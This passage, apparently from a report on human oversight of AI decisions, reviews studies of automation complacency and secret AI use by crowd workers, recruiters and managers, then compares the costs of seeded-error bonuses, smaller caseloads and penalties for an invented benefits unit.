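| Standard | 6p | None |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p on any photograph |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, but only where the AI was unsure |

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the joint results. The flat bonus led people to pursue the extra pennies and sacrifice accuracy. An employer can therefore get more independent work without raising the maximum pay, but it has to direct that work to cases where a person is likely to improve the result.

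The experiment's software recorded whether people had chosen to work alone. An employer usually can't tell, so a bonus for "independent" work would also go to reviewers who had secretly delegated the work. A bonus for finding seeded errors that chatbots miss avoids this problem.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often and got more answers right when they were paid for accuracy. But they were still less willing than people who had no AI to ask to admit that they didn't know.

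### Asking people not to use AI

The best-known attempt to prevent secret AI use is now mostly of historical interest. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, paid 720 people on Prolific to summarise medical abstracts. Some got no instruction about AI, some got an indirect request to use their own words, and some got a direct request not to use a language model. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some of them, by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They used a text detector to estimate the share of AI-written summaries in each group:

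| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by a little over 40%. Each group had about 80 people, so each group's figure is uncertain by roughly five to seven percentage points. The indirect request had no clear effect by itself, which is a good reason to ask people directly not to use AI.

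The measures had side effects. Among summaries that the detector classed as human, those written after a direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. Disabling copy and paste also removed one of the best signs of AI use. Workers who broke the rule often didn't admit it. Of 31 who gave themselves away, for example by finishing impossibly fast or pasting in text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted using AI.

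The obstacles would probably be less effective today, because a chatbot can read a photograph of the screen. A clear request still takes almost no effort, but the experiment suggests it probably wouldn't be enough. Even under the strictest combinations, AI still wrote about one in six summaries, although participants had no quota and only one abstract to summarise.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

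People who become careless with a good AI might stay alert with a worse one. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua knew the right answers because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics. Some recruiters got no AI advice, while the others got advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and all could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

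The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | about 75.4% | about 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | about 30 | about 19 |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, a statistically significant difference. They didn't open significantly more of the file, so they seem to have thought longer about much the same information. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the worse AI did better on a score that also counted how confident they were, but this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

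The experiment is therefore good evidence that people put in less time when they expect the AI to be right, but weak evidence that this makes the final decisions worse. It didn't test whether pay can prevent the effect, because every group had the same bonus.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. If the recruiters with the 85% AI had always followed it, they would have been right 85% of the time. They followed it on only about 74% of applications, and their changes lowered accuracy by about ten points. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several words besides the percentages, so nobody can tell which difference made people spend longer.

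Collins has a strong case for removing the recruiters from a pure prediction task like this one. Where a law or contract requires human judgement, the employer can't remove them, but it shouldn't choose a worse AI to keep them attentive. An AI that is right 75% of the time makes two-thirds more mistakes than one that is right 85% of the time, and the recruiters who used the less accurate AI were still right only about 75% of the time. Seeded errors are a safer way to keep reviewers alert.

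### Calling the AI an "employee"

Some firms give AI agents names and job titles, which could make the people who check their work feel less responsible. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study with the research institute of the consulting firm BCG, tested this on 813 managers in human resources and finance. The managers had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. The researchers told some managers that the drafter was an AI tool, some that it was an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others that it was a human employee called Alex.

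Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference to any main outcome. It had effects only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts (23% of managers in the initial survey). In that group, the "employee" label lowered the score for finding errors by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. It raised requests for a second reviewer from 50% to 72%, even though an unnecessary request cost the manager money. These managers also assigned nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight points more to the AI.

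If the 23% held in the final sample, these results come from only about 60 managers per label. Firms that put AI on their charts also differ from others in size, industry and enthusiasm for AI. Wiles and colleagues checked several such explanations, and none produced the same pattern. Still, an effect that appears only in a small subgroup needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Some public accounts overgeneralize the finding that managers found 18% fewer errors, which applies only to managers at firms that list AI agents. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the drop without mentioning this subgroup, and Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Fortune, 2026) also presents it as a general result. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* correctly limits it to the subgroup.

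In the same subgroup, managers missed more errors under the "employee" label than under the "tool" label, so they had more reason to ask for help. Their decisions about whether to ask also matched how well they had done about 17 points more often, which means the extra requests for review weren't just a way of passing on the work. In a real firm, though, the second reviewer might be just as inattentive.

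Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for each AI agent's work and setting minimum standards for reviewing that work. These two measures, and referring to the system as a tool, take so little effort that weak evidence is enough to justify adopting them.

### Smaller caseloads and paid time

A smaller caseload makes each check less of a burden, especially late in the day, when every extra minute delays the reviewer's trip home. The best evidence for this is still indirect and comes from the Dutch nurses who skipped far more barcode checks when they had more patients. Similarly, in an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants labelling data with an AI's help were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Better software could therefore achieve some of what a smaller caseload does. An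 employer discourages reviewers from disagreeing with the system if overruling it takes six clicks and a paragraph of reasons while approving takes one click.

A smaller caseload helps reviewers who delegate because they can't finish their work. But it costs money, and reviewers who delegate out of boredom will probably keep delegating and work shorter days.

Extra time may also make little difference to contractors who are still paid per finished case. Contractors paid by the hour, with a realistic time allowance for each case, gain much less by rushing. This follows from the incentive model, and an employer could test it by randomly assigning contractors to hourly or per-case pay. Hourly pay may slow down people who were already working properly, and the employer will then be tempted to set a quota again.

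### Fewer but deeper checks

An employer can also have the same staff check fewer decisions, each one thoroughly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people reduce their effort when an AI gives a confident prediction. The best policy in the analysis let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. An employer could therefore hide it to prevent anchoring and lose little of the benefit.

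Suppose the invented unit's system can rank its decisions by confidence, and the less confident half contains 160 of the 200 errors it makes each day. The unit could have people check only those 1,000 decisions and give them twice as long for each. Reviewers would catch more errors than before if the extra time raised their catch rate by more than a quarter, for example from 60% to above 75%. If the system's confidence predicts errors poorly and the less confident half contains only 120, even a perfect check of that half would catch no more errors than reviewers catch now at a 60% rate.

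The main risk is that nobody reviews the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. These may be the worst ones, and an applicant with an unusual case could be refused without any human involvement. The unit would also have to check a random sample of the high-confidence decisions. Where the law gives people a right to human involvement, the unit might not be able to divide the cases this way.

### Rotation and work without AI

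Rotating reviewers between jobs, or having them decide some cases without seeing the system's answer, could relieve boredom and preserve their skills. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Prasanna Tambe, who studies AI at the school, suggests taking AI away periodically for this purpose.

One theoretical result suggests that occasional practice may not be enough. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives the share of cases that people must work themselves to keep their skills constant as

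$$h_{\min}=\frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma},$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is how quickly people learn from its failures, and $\gamma$ is how quickly skills fade. If $\varphi$ is twice $\gamma$, the share is 91% when the AI fails on 5% of cases and 99% when it fails on 0.5%. For radiology, the paper puts the share above nine in ten, which would leave little point in having the AI. These high figures depend on the assumption that people learn mainly from the AI's failures. If they also learn a lot from ordinary cases, much less practice might do.

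Rotation can also spread bad habits if reviewers adopt each team's practices, as the Australian nurses did on each ward. If reviewers move too often, they never get to know a type of case well enough to notice what is missing.

### Penalties and personal liability

A penalty works like a reward in reverse, and costs the employer little if nobody has to pay it. In the invented unit, a reviewer who delegates all 50 cases saves $100 of effort a day, or $1,000 over the ten working days of the seeded-error test. To deter this, the penalty times the extra chance of getting flagged must exceed $1,000. The catch rates assumed earlier for that test give very different answers:

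| Readers catch | Chatbot catches | Honest readers flagged | Delegators flagged | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.6% | 97% | about $1,040 |
| 44% | 20% | 53% | 97% | about $2,300 |
| 44% | 71% | 53% | 4% | No penalty works |

In the second case, more than half the honest reviewers would face the penalty every two weeks. In the last case, reviewers who read the file would be the most likely to be punished, so the penalty would push honest people to use the chatbot.

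A very large penalty is unlikely to make frequent testing unnecessary. Reviewers can't lose much more than their job, and an employer that has threatened to ruin somebody over one case may not go through with it. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) consider a similar idea for buyers of AI services, who could in theory inspect almost nothing and promise an enormous payment when an inspection goes well. They treat this as unrealistic and restrict their model to exclude it.

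Penalties probably work best when they take away something the reviewer values. ICML rejected the papers of reviewers who broke its ban, though this also penalized their co-authors. An employer could withdraw a privilege that depends on trust, such as working from home or checking the most sensitive cases. Withdrawing a privilege is easier to reverse than dismissal if the reviewer turns out to be innocent.

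Personal liability goes further by making reviewers answer for wrong decisions, whether or not they delegated. Wiles and colleagues cite research by Lerner and Tetlock showing that people examine information more carefully when they expect somebody to evaluate their judgement. But Holstein and colleagues' formula shows why liability could backfire. Punishing mistakes encourages reviewers to consult any chatbot that might prevent one. It can also lead them to choose whichever verdict is easiest to defend, which in a benefits office may mean refusing people who qualify. It is also unfair to hold reviewers liable for 50 checks a day if they have time for only 30. Requiring reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen decisions in person would create some of the same sense of responsibility with less fear.

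### What two of these changes would cost the unit

Suppose each of the unit's 40 reviewers costs $240 for an eight-hour day. Halving the caseload to 25 would require another 40 reviewers. The unit could instead keep the caseload at 50, seed 5% of it and pay the $67 bonus calculated above. Each reviewer would see an average of 2.5 seeds a day, and one who reads the files and catches 80% of them would earn about $133 a day in bonuses. The seeds would also displace about 100 real cases a day, so the unit would need two more reviewers.

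| | Halve the caseload | Pay a bonus for seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviewers | 40 | 2 |
| Their pay per day | $9,600 | $480 |
| Bonuses per day | None | about $5,600 |
| Total per day | $9,600 | about $6,080 |
| Total per year (250 days) | $2.4 million | about $1.5 million |

The bonus scheme is expensive because most of the money goes to people who were already doing the check. If it got all six delegators to read the cases themselves and catch 80% of the system's errors, the unit would catch about 12 more errors a day, at roughly $500 each. Halving the caseload would be equally good value if it led the unit to catch about 19 more errors a day. That seems possible, because a smaller caseload would also give the 34 honest reviewers more time.

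The unit could make the bonus far cheaper by paying it out of existing salaries. With fixed pay of $107 a day, a reader who catches 80% of the seeds would still earn $240, and a delegator whose chatbot catches 20% would earn about $140. The scheme would then cost only the $480 for the two extra reviewers, though the unit would still have to prepare the seeds. But an honest reviewer who catches 44%, like the experts in *EduPanel*, would earn about $180, a quarter less than now, despite doing the job as well as many experts can. Reviewers would have good reason to oppose this, and some of the best might leave.

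Neither calculation matters if the quota is impossible. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, no bonus can make people do 50 in a day. At that pace, the unit would need 63 reviewers, 23 more than it has, at an extra $5,520 a day. It can cheaply measure how long a proper check takes by timing a few reviewers who work without AI in a supervised room.

If the quota is merely tight, the unit could run the randomised trial suggested earlier, with 20 reviewers on the smaller caseload. Ten temporary reviewers would have to take over the other 500 cases a day, costing about $48,000 for 20 working days. Seeding a few errors into everyone's work would show whether the 20 catch more of them than their colleagues, before the unit commits to $2.4 million a year.
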